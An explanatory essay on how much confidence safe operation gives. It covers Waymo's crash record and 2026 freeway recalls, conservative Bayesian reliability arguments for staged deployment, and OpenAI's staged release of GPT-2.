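Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, with trained operators behind the wheel who could take over. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, says the service also expanded in steps within a region, spreading south from San Francisco from August 2024, reaching Mountain View in June 2025 and then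 moving on towards San José.

Waymo publishes its crash record alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. An injury crash is any crash in which someone reported an injury, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

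| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Readers can check Waymo's published figure of 841 fewer injury crashes from the crash rates. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have had about 182 over 271.3 million miles. At 3.77 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. The difference is 841 crashes, a reduction of 82%.

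Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55. These figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Three is few enough that luck could have affected the count, but even the highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence would produce about eight crashes over the same distance, 87% below the human estimate. Random variation can't explain a gap that large, so the claim depends on whether the human estimate is right.

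In the table, Waymo's rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human estimate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the difference between the 65% reduction in Los Angeles and the 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore comes from the human estimate, which is a reason to examine that estimate closely.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove. Drivers often don't call the police, whereas a robotaxi company has to report even minor crashes, so the raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo. Waymo corrects for this with a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, the human rate for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that the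 true share may vary between cities. If drivers in San Francisco report more of their injury crashes than the average American, the correction overestimates the human rate there. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag, so it probably underestimates the human rates for those.

Next, Waymo adjusts for location. Its cars spend much of their time in busy districts where people crash more often, so it gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. This is sound because a city-wide average would include quiet suburbs that the cars seldom visit. But the mileage data are annual averages that don't show what time of day people drove. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the estimate is too low if Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than people do, and too high if it does a smaller share. Weather could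 also matter. Waymo suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, while human drivers who stayed out in such conditions remain in the comparison.

The estimate for human drivers covers only surface streets, where Waymo mostly drives. Freeways usually have fewer injury crashes per mile, so including them would have made people look safer than they are on surface streets. Excluding freeways makes the comparison fairer, but the result doesn't apply to them.

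Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but comparing it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the police records. This can exclude crashes that a robotaxi helped cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo car that took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle hit the Waymo. Police records would also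 leave out a human driver who caused a crash this way, so the comparison is fair unless robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do. They may well do so, since Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that most of Waymo's own mistakes involved stopping in dangerous places.

None of these choices is likely to reverse the result for injuries. If Waymo had used the lowest human estimate in the table, Phoenix's 1.95, for every city and had not corrected for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 1.3, still about twice Waymo's 0.67.

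### What the record shows about deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one to reach statistical significance. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no other company has driven enough miles either.

Federal records list at least two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars before the end of June 2026. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, the Waymo's speed was 0 mph, according to the report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The other happened in Tempe, Arizona, that September. Waymo's report to NHTSA says its car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian. According to Boing Boing (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of the empty car, and another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled. CBS News' *Man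 dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes another death, which happened after the data end and outside the five areas they cover. Dallas police said a car hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Waymo may not have been to blame for any of these deaths, but its crash counts include crashes regardless of fault, so a comparable count of deaths must do the same. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles, somewhat below the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. But the 95% upper bound is about 2.3, so the true rate could be far lower than that of human drivers or twice as high.

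Even this comparison is rough. The figure of 1.09 includes freeways and country roads. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while the Waymo figure includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if other vehicles were also involved. With two deaths, the fleet would need about 578 million miles to bring the upper bound down to 1.09. A third death would raise that to about 711 million.

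The fall of about 95% in serious injuries implies a similar fall in deaths only if serious crashes are as likely to be fatal with Waymo cars as with human drivers. Waymo's three or so serious crashes probably include both deaths, which would make most of them fatal. That is too few crashes to show how the fatality rates compare, but it doesn't support assuming they are equal.

Waymo also cites a simulation based on fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths from the kinds of crash that people cause, but the simulation can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

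### Company data, new software and empty cars

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The best answer so far is a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), most of whom work at IIHS. *Rise of the machines* compared human drivers with Waymo cars over about 50 million driverless miles. To account for unreported crashes, Waymo had raised the human count, but these researchers read the descriptions of robotaxi crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the crashes, across all companies, met this standard.

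Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own 82%, although the method was different and the data ended in 2024. Results varied by city. Crashes of all kinds were 76% less frequent in Phoenix, 35% less frequent in San Francisco, and 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small.

The analysis was independent, but the data came largely from Waymo, which wrote the crash descriptions and supplied the mileage. Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also consider their method unsustainable because it requires people to read a growing number of reports.

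Another objection, raised by MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, is that today's vehicles and software may differ from those that drove many of the miles (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them by software version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. In June, Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 220 million miles. Three months later, after about 50 million more miles, the figure was still 82%, so the cars can't have performed drastically differently over the newer miles. This offers some reassurance, but it can't rule out a serious fault in the next update.

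Koopman argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with all human drivers, some of whom are drunk or driving 20-year-old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its service changes the roads as they are, and that nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

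Empty cars raise a different problem, because they have fewer people inside to injure. Hatlestad (2026), a transport campaigner, says in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo drove nearly half of its 121 million miles in California over 18 months without a passenger. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seats, and Waymo's crashes in which an airbag went off are also down by 82%, so empty seats can't account for much of the reduction.

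The empty miles matter more for the claim that people are better off. If every mile with a passenger requires another without one, the injury crash rate for passenger miles doubles from 0.67 to 1.34, which is still about 64% below the human figure of 3.77 if the passenger would otherwise have driven. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. The threshold depends on what the rides replace. Waymo could drive more than five miles for each mile of human driving it replaces before the expected number of injury crashes rose. But if a ride replaces a bus journey, or would not otherwise have happened, all of its miles add risk.

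### Whether a lower average is safe enough

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, considers a lower average rate of harm only a starting point. In one thought experiment, every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding robotaxis that have just run a red light. Koopman expects the public would be outraged and thinks the outrage would be justified.

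Koopman therefore proposes several minimum requirements, and a good score on one can't make up for failing another. A car should cause no more harm on average than comparable human-driven cars. It also should not shift risk onto a particular group of road users, break traffic rules without good reason, or have an unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall.

A strict version of this rule could lead to more deaths. In the thought experiment, banning the robotaxis would lead to 30,000 more a year. Waymo cites RAND modelling which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Koopman accepts that the rule might save somewhat fewer lives at first, and would allow deployment once the cars meet every threshold, even if they are not perfect. How much the two positions differ in practice depends on whether a developer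 can stop the dangerous behaviour without taking the whole fleet off the road.

Waymo judges whether its cars are "safe enough" in reviews before each release, and does not claim that its crash statistics show that they are. The statistics are some evidence on Koopman's requirement about shifting risk, though. Waymo cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, so there is no sign that passengers are safer at the expense of pedestrians.

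Waymo's record on traffic rules is worse. It recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some of them passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the problem in November 2026, and that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Passing a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so even a serious fault of this kind may not show up in the injury figures.

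### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. At the launch, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, noted that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity there can differ from those on city streets. Construction and police activity later caused the company the most trouble.

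Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed work zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company described more than a dozen such incidents when it filed a recall in June. Waymo changed the software and began restoring freeway rides in late July.

The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Just three days earlier, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils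 autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Waymo had adjusted where its cars could drive in order to reduce that risk.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide, but continued on city streets. It also filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to obey police officers directing traffic, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

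The closed-lane incidents contradicted the claim that the changes made after May had fixed the problem. They also showed that millions of miles in cities were poor evidence of how the cars would handle freeway work zones. In a city, a car that can't interpret its surroundings can often just brake, but at freeway speeds it needs much more room to stop, and there may be no time to ask a remote operator for help. Koopman, whom Clubic quotes, thinks the cars have trouble with subtle details such as a gap between two traffic cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The incidents do not refute its published injury figures, which compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

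The regulator acted before anyone was hurt. This was sensible, because cars enter closed lanes far more often than they hit workers, so evidence of danger arrives sooner. But entering a closed lane is only a proxy for harm, and the public accounts omit how many closures the cars met and how often human drivers make the same mistake. Eleven incidents would be alarming if the cars had met 100 closures, but much less so if they had met 100,000. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but nobody outside the company can check that without those figures.

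CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department's public statement does not specify an acceptable failure rate. If the limit were one failure per 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that they met it. Those closures would have to include the awkward layouts that confused the cars before. Waymo is still testing on freeways outside California with specialists at the wheel, so it could collect much of that evidence before carrying passengers on freeways again, provided it counts every time a specialist has to take over as a failure.

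## How much confidence safe early operation gives

A company that expands a driverless service from one city to the next relies partly on the fact that nothing has gone badly wrong so far. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how large the next step should be. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to calculate this. "Bootstrapping" here means that a little initial confidence justifies a little operation and, if that goes well, some more.

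### Requirements too strict to test

The mathematics grew out of an older problem in aviation, where some safety-critical equipment was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. The requirement was reasonable, since even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could demonstrate that complex software met it, because a program can fall far short of the requirement and still pass any test that is practical to run.

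Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

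Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one set of test data for a military-style command and control system, increasing the running time nearly twelvefold raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the basic message was right. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment would recognise every failure. They also said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what other evidence people have about it, so they had not set a universal limit, contrary to what some readers had assumed.

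### Updating a belief with the worst-case prior

Assessors can use Bayesian inference to combine that other evidence with a test record. They start with a prior, which is the probability they give each possibility before the test, and update it according to how likely the result would be if that possibility were true.

Take a delivery robot that has crossed n roads without causing an accident. Let θ be the prior probability that its software has no dangerous fault, in which case it will never cause one. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that it causes an accident on any given crossing. A faultless robot was certain to produce this clean record, while a faulty one had a chance of (1 − x)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of m more safe crossings is:

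[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

Because x is unknown, an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which states how probable each possible value of x is. The assessor would usually choose a convenient curve that they couldn't defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, here just θ, and uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer while remaining consistent with those beliefs. In this case, that prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value of x.

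That value is moderate, because a robot with a high accident rate would probably have had an accident already, and one with a very low rate would probably get through the next m crossings too. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the robot will make as many crossings again, so m = n. Writing u for (1 − x)ⁿ, the assessor minimises (0.9 + 0.1u²)/(0.9 + 0.1u). Setting the derivative to zero gives u² + 18u − 9 = 0, so u is about 0.487. The worst case is therefore a fault that had a 49% chance of staying hidden so far. For a robot that has made 1,000 crossings, that means an accident about once in 1,400 crossings. Putting u back into the formula gives a 97.4% chance that the next n crossings are safe.

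*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version of the problem. When the assessor states only θ, its solution for the lowest chance reduces to (1 − x)ᵐ(n + m)/n at the worst x. This gives 92.7% for ten times as many crossings as before. For five times as many, it gives 94%, the figure that Bishop and colleagues report.

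| Further uses, compared with past safe uses | θ = 50% | θ = 90% | θ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| As many again | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Five times as many | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Ten times as many | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| Any number | above 50% | above 90% | above 99% |

These figures hold for large n and depend only on the ratio of future to past use. The confidence that a robot will double its safe record is 97.4% whether it has made 1,000 safe crossings or a million. A longer record therefore justifies a longer next period of use at the same level of confidence.

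The table also shows why small steps help. An assessor who gives the robot a 50% chance of being faultless can be 97% confident about a step a tenth as long as the record so far. Bishop and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence requires a prior of 82% to double the record, 50% to extend it by a fifth, and 7% to extend it by a twenty-fifth.

Small steps don't make the robot any safer, though. If it has a fault, it will eventually cause an accident, so the chance of an accident over a long enough period is 1 − θ however the operator divides up the crossings. Small steps do let the operator stop after the first accident, with ten robots on the streets instead of ten thousand, and they give the operator time between steps to look for the fault in other ways.

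### Where the prior comes from

In each column of the table, confidence falls towards θ as the planned use grows. A decision to run a system for much longer than anyone has yet run it therefore depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed at the start.

θ could be based on the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But "success" means that each earlier product really was as reliable as required, which is very hard to establish. The earlier products would also have to be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

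Careful development does not guarantee safety either. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers did not even record how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false. Such records would be a good source of values for θ.

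A strong prior can greatly reduce the driving needed. According to Bishop and colleagues, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death falls to 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target. A 90% belief means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so a record without deaths has to be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely for the very safe cars as for cars that only just miss the target. It takes 69 million miles to reach that ratio.

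This test gives a sceptic little reason for confidence. Cars with the human death rate would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so the test would pass nearly half of the designs it was meant to reject. The assessor must also start with a belief much stronger than the claim being tested.

For driverless cars on public roads, θ can't be the probability of perfection, because nobody expects their software to be faultless. Bishop and colleagues instead use the probability that the accident rate is below some very small limit, which works as long as accidents at that rate would add almost nothing to the risk over the period considered. In their example, simulations and track tests make an assessor 80% confident that a car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, close to the human rate for fatal crashes. The assessor wants a 90% chance of no accident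 in each stage of testing, which allows each stage to be up to three times as long as all the driving before it. One car drives 10,000 km in the first month, three cars each drive that distance in the second, and nine do in the third. The fleet has then driven 130,000 km in total, so the next stage can be up to 390,000 km.

On its own, 130,000 km of driving without an accident would be consistent with a rate of one accident every 43,000 km, so nearly all the confidence comes from the 80%.

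### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that meets the chosen confidence level. With a prior of 92% and a required confidence of 95%, it is about five times the operation so far. If the fleet stays the same size, operation is proportional to time, so two months without a mishap (their word for whatever harmful event the assessor is trying to rule out) would cover the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot.

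A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a horizon of k times past operation lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past period. For k = 5, that is 1.45, so a year without a mishap would cover the operator for roughly another year and a half instead of five years.

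The paper applies this to self-driving vehicles on a restricted site, such as trucks in a mine. Five trucks run for 24 months, giving 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, which five trucks would take ten years to use up. If the factory then adds ten trucks a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the horizon from falling below about 15 months.

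The horizon gives the operator time to react. If a fleet grows so fast that its horizon is only a few weeks, the operator has to decide whether to continue before much new evidence arrives. Bishop and colleagues also find that a sudden rise in production shortens the horizon only temporarily, provided no mishaps occur, because the larger fleet collects evidence faster.

### When the calculation applies

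A record of safe operation supports predictions about future safety only if the vehicles stay the same. Bishop and colleagues think this condition may well hold for machines in mines and factories, whose owners avoid altering critical functions. It doesn't hold for driverless cars, which get frequent software updates. Experience with the old version can still count if the developer shows convincingly that the update made the car no less safe, but this needs its own evidence because a bad fix can introduce a new fault.

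For an early record to predict later safety, the way the systems are used must also stay the same. A driving record from the summer is weak evidence about winter, and a single test car cannot cover every region where a future fleet will drive. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is an example of this problem.

Uses should also be independent of one another. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, tested what happens when the assessor isn't sure that uses are independent. As the clean record grows, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls, eventually to zero. This is because a long run of easy conditions could produce a spotless record even in a system that fails too often, and once the record is long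 enough, that explanation starts to look better than the system being safe enough. In their examples, the less the assessor doubts independence, the longer the simple calculation remains a good guide.

Finally, these figures assume that observers notice every mishap. If they miss half at random, a clean log of n uses gives only as much evidence as n/2 fully observed uses, and the 97.4% confidence in running as long again without a mishap falls to about 96%. But if they cannot detect some kind of mishap at all, a clean log provides no evidence about it, and only the 90% prior remains.

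People also have to agree on what counts as a mishap. Bishop and colleagues count only those caused by the design of the self-driving function, not those caused by mechanical breakdowns or other drivers' recklessness. They would ideally include near misses, but those may not appear in the records. If a car enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, the definition determines whether the record is still clean.

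### Koopman's objection

Koopman rejected this whole approach in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, a December 2022 talk to safety engineers. Koopman argued that accumulating test miles in this way exposes other road users to undue risk, and that arguments based on a system being "probably perfect" do too. Rolling out software updates in phases has the same problem.

In the earlier example, the assessor accepted up to a 10% chance of an accident over 390,000 km of testing. If "accident" means a fatal crash, human drivers would have about a 0.3% chance of one over the same distance, so the limit would be nearly 40 times the human risk. If it means any crash reported to the police, human drivers would have about a 37% chance, so the limit would be well below the human risk. The real risk in testing may be much lower than this 10% worst case, but pedestrians have no say in whether to accept it.

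Bishop and colleagues answer part of this concern. Their method requires substantial evidence before the first public trip, so a company can't put cars on the road just to see whether they are safe. It also limits how much driving may follow and, for ordinary cars, applies only to an early period. They suggest that regulators could use it to keep the risk at a level the regulators consider acceptable. However, the method can't show that the 80% was justified. If the assessor was too optimistic, the public bears the extra risk until the first mishap reveals it.

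Koopman proposes basing decisions to expand deployment on the strength of the safety case instead of the miles driven. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman in which engineers keep updating the safety argument with data from operation, including near misses and other warning signs as well as crashes. For example, if the argument depends on a car recognising roadworks, one failure to do so undermines that step, and engineers can act before anyone is hurt.

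Still, the engineers have to decide how many cars to allow next month, and an argument that looks sound doesn't give them that number. A defensible θ would also have to come from the safety case. So the disagreement seems to me to be more about whether anyone can justify a high enough θ for a car on public roads than about the formula.

### Failures, fixes and repeated looks

A single mishap reduces confidence to zero in the basic calculation. It rules out the possibility that the system is faultless, and because the assessor has made no assumption about how often a faulty system fails, the worst case is one that nearly always fails. Bishop and colleagues think this is a fair response to a serious accident early on, but not to a later one, since even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident.

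Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can remain confident in a system after a failure if they can also justify beliefs about how bad the system might be. In one example, the assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. If the assessor assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, this takes 4,602 tasks without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one of them fails. Under a conservative analysis that uses only part of that assumption, the totals are 46,861 and 52,320.

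The detail in the failure log also matters. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Until the monitor fails, it makes no difference whether the log would distinguish the two. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs about 10 billion more to regain 95% confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, and about 10 trillion more if it records which kind. A monitor that meets its overall target might almost never make that particular kind of error, so seeing one is stronger evidence that the monitor misses its target than an unlabelled failure would be. Even the most conservative analysis of the available data can therefore be far too optimistic.

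Developers usually respond to a failure by fixing the fault and restarting the count of successful uses. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use and must complete 2,995 uses in a row without failure to pass. Its chance of passing on a single attempt is 5%. If the fixes do nothing and the developer restarts after each failure, its chance of passing within ten attempts is 40%. It is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

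Looking at the data repeatedly causes a similar problem even without restarts. A standard statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when used once does so about 14% of the time when used at five evenly spaced points as the data come in. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists established remedies. Alpha spending divides the permitted error among the planned looks, and confidence sequences are bounds that remain valid however often people check them. Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the number of looks in this way, if the assessor sets the prior beforehand and doesn't change it to suit the results.

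Lonkar proposes a way to test AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. If an agent tries twenty changes and keeps the one with the best score, some of that score is probably luck, so Lonkar would freeze each proposed change and test it on fresh data. Small updates can also add up to a large decline. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without any single test failing. Lonkar would therefore compare the most important abilities with those of a fixed reference version, and require a separate test before anyone replaces that reference. So far the method has been tested in simulation but not on a real agent.

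## Staged release of language models, from GPT-2 to 2026

A new language model can differ greatly from the last one, so the old model's clean record is weaker evidence about the new one than it would be for mining trucks, which may run the same software for years. Developers still release models in steps, partly to learn from each step and partly to limit the damage if they have misjudged a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a gradual release over a set period, with time between stages for monitoring and research on possible harms. A stage tests a safety claim only if its results could change what the developer does next.

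### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published the smallest version immediately and held back the other three. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November.

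*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay in releasing GPT-2 as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI also wanted to use findings from the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones. It recruited four research groups to study how people might misuse GPT-2, how convincing and biased its text was, and how easily software could detect that text.

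At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain used the GPT-2 models to continue a real New York Times article and showed people the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's samples credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model in August, it reported a slightly different comparison, 72% for GPT-2 against 83% for the newspaper, and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

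Hand-picked outputs show a model at its best, so Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up that used an automated process instead and scored credibility out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest model, because it was only slightly more convincing than one that was already public. That comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the risk added by releasing the largest model, but small increases can add up over several releases, and the previous increase in model size had raised the score by more than three times as much.

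OpenAI also trained a detector, which was about 95% accurate on text from the largest model. Half of the test samples were machine-written, but the share on a real website might be far lower. If 1% of a million posts came from GPT-2 and the detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be false alarms. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and concluded that its detector was not good enough to use alone.

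Researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. In August, OpenAI had said it might change its plan to release the largest model because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model. It set no threshold and released the largest model despite the propaganda result, so it is hard to know what finding would have stopped the release.

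By November, withholding the model would have achieved less. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models since August. The company said it kept to its plan to give others an example of a complete staged release, so it was now testing the procedure at least as much as the model.

### What the absence of misuse could show

Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

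How much a lack of observed misuse tells us depends on how likely the monitoring was to notice it. Suppose there is an even chance that a group is already misusing the model. If the monitoring would catch that group 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If it would catch the group only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 49%. The higher detection rate may fit amateurs on public forums, but the lower one is closer for professional propagandists. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They thought that skilled, well-funded groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but also the hardest to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with it.

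The record also covered only the smaller models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, so six months without visible misuse of a weaker model could not show that nobody would misuse a stronger one. Those six months did provide some evidence against the fear that low-skilled users would quickly flood the internet with fake text, because such users would have been the easiest to spot.

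The evidence that GPT-2 was beneficial was no stronger. Solaiman and colleagues listed early uses in code completion, grammar correction, poetry and games, and saw this variety as a reason to expect further benefits from larger models. The list shows that people found uses for GPT-2, but nobody had compared, for example, programmers who used it for code completion with programmers who did not.

### The argument for iterative deployment

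OpenAI later adopted the principle of "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models, studying how people use them and applying the lessons to the next model. Its early 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this principle on a view of how AI progresses towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person.

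If AI progress were discontinuous, systems would suddenly go from solving toy problems to transforming the world. Developers could learn little from earlier, weaker systems, so they could only practise for the change by treating current models with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps with safety.

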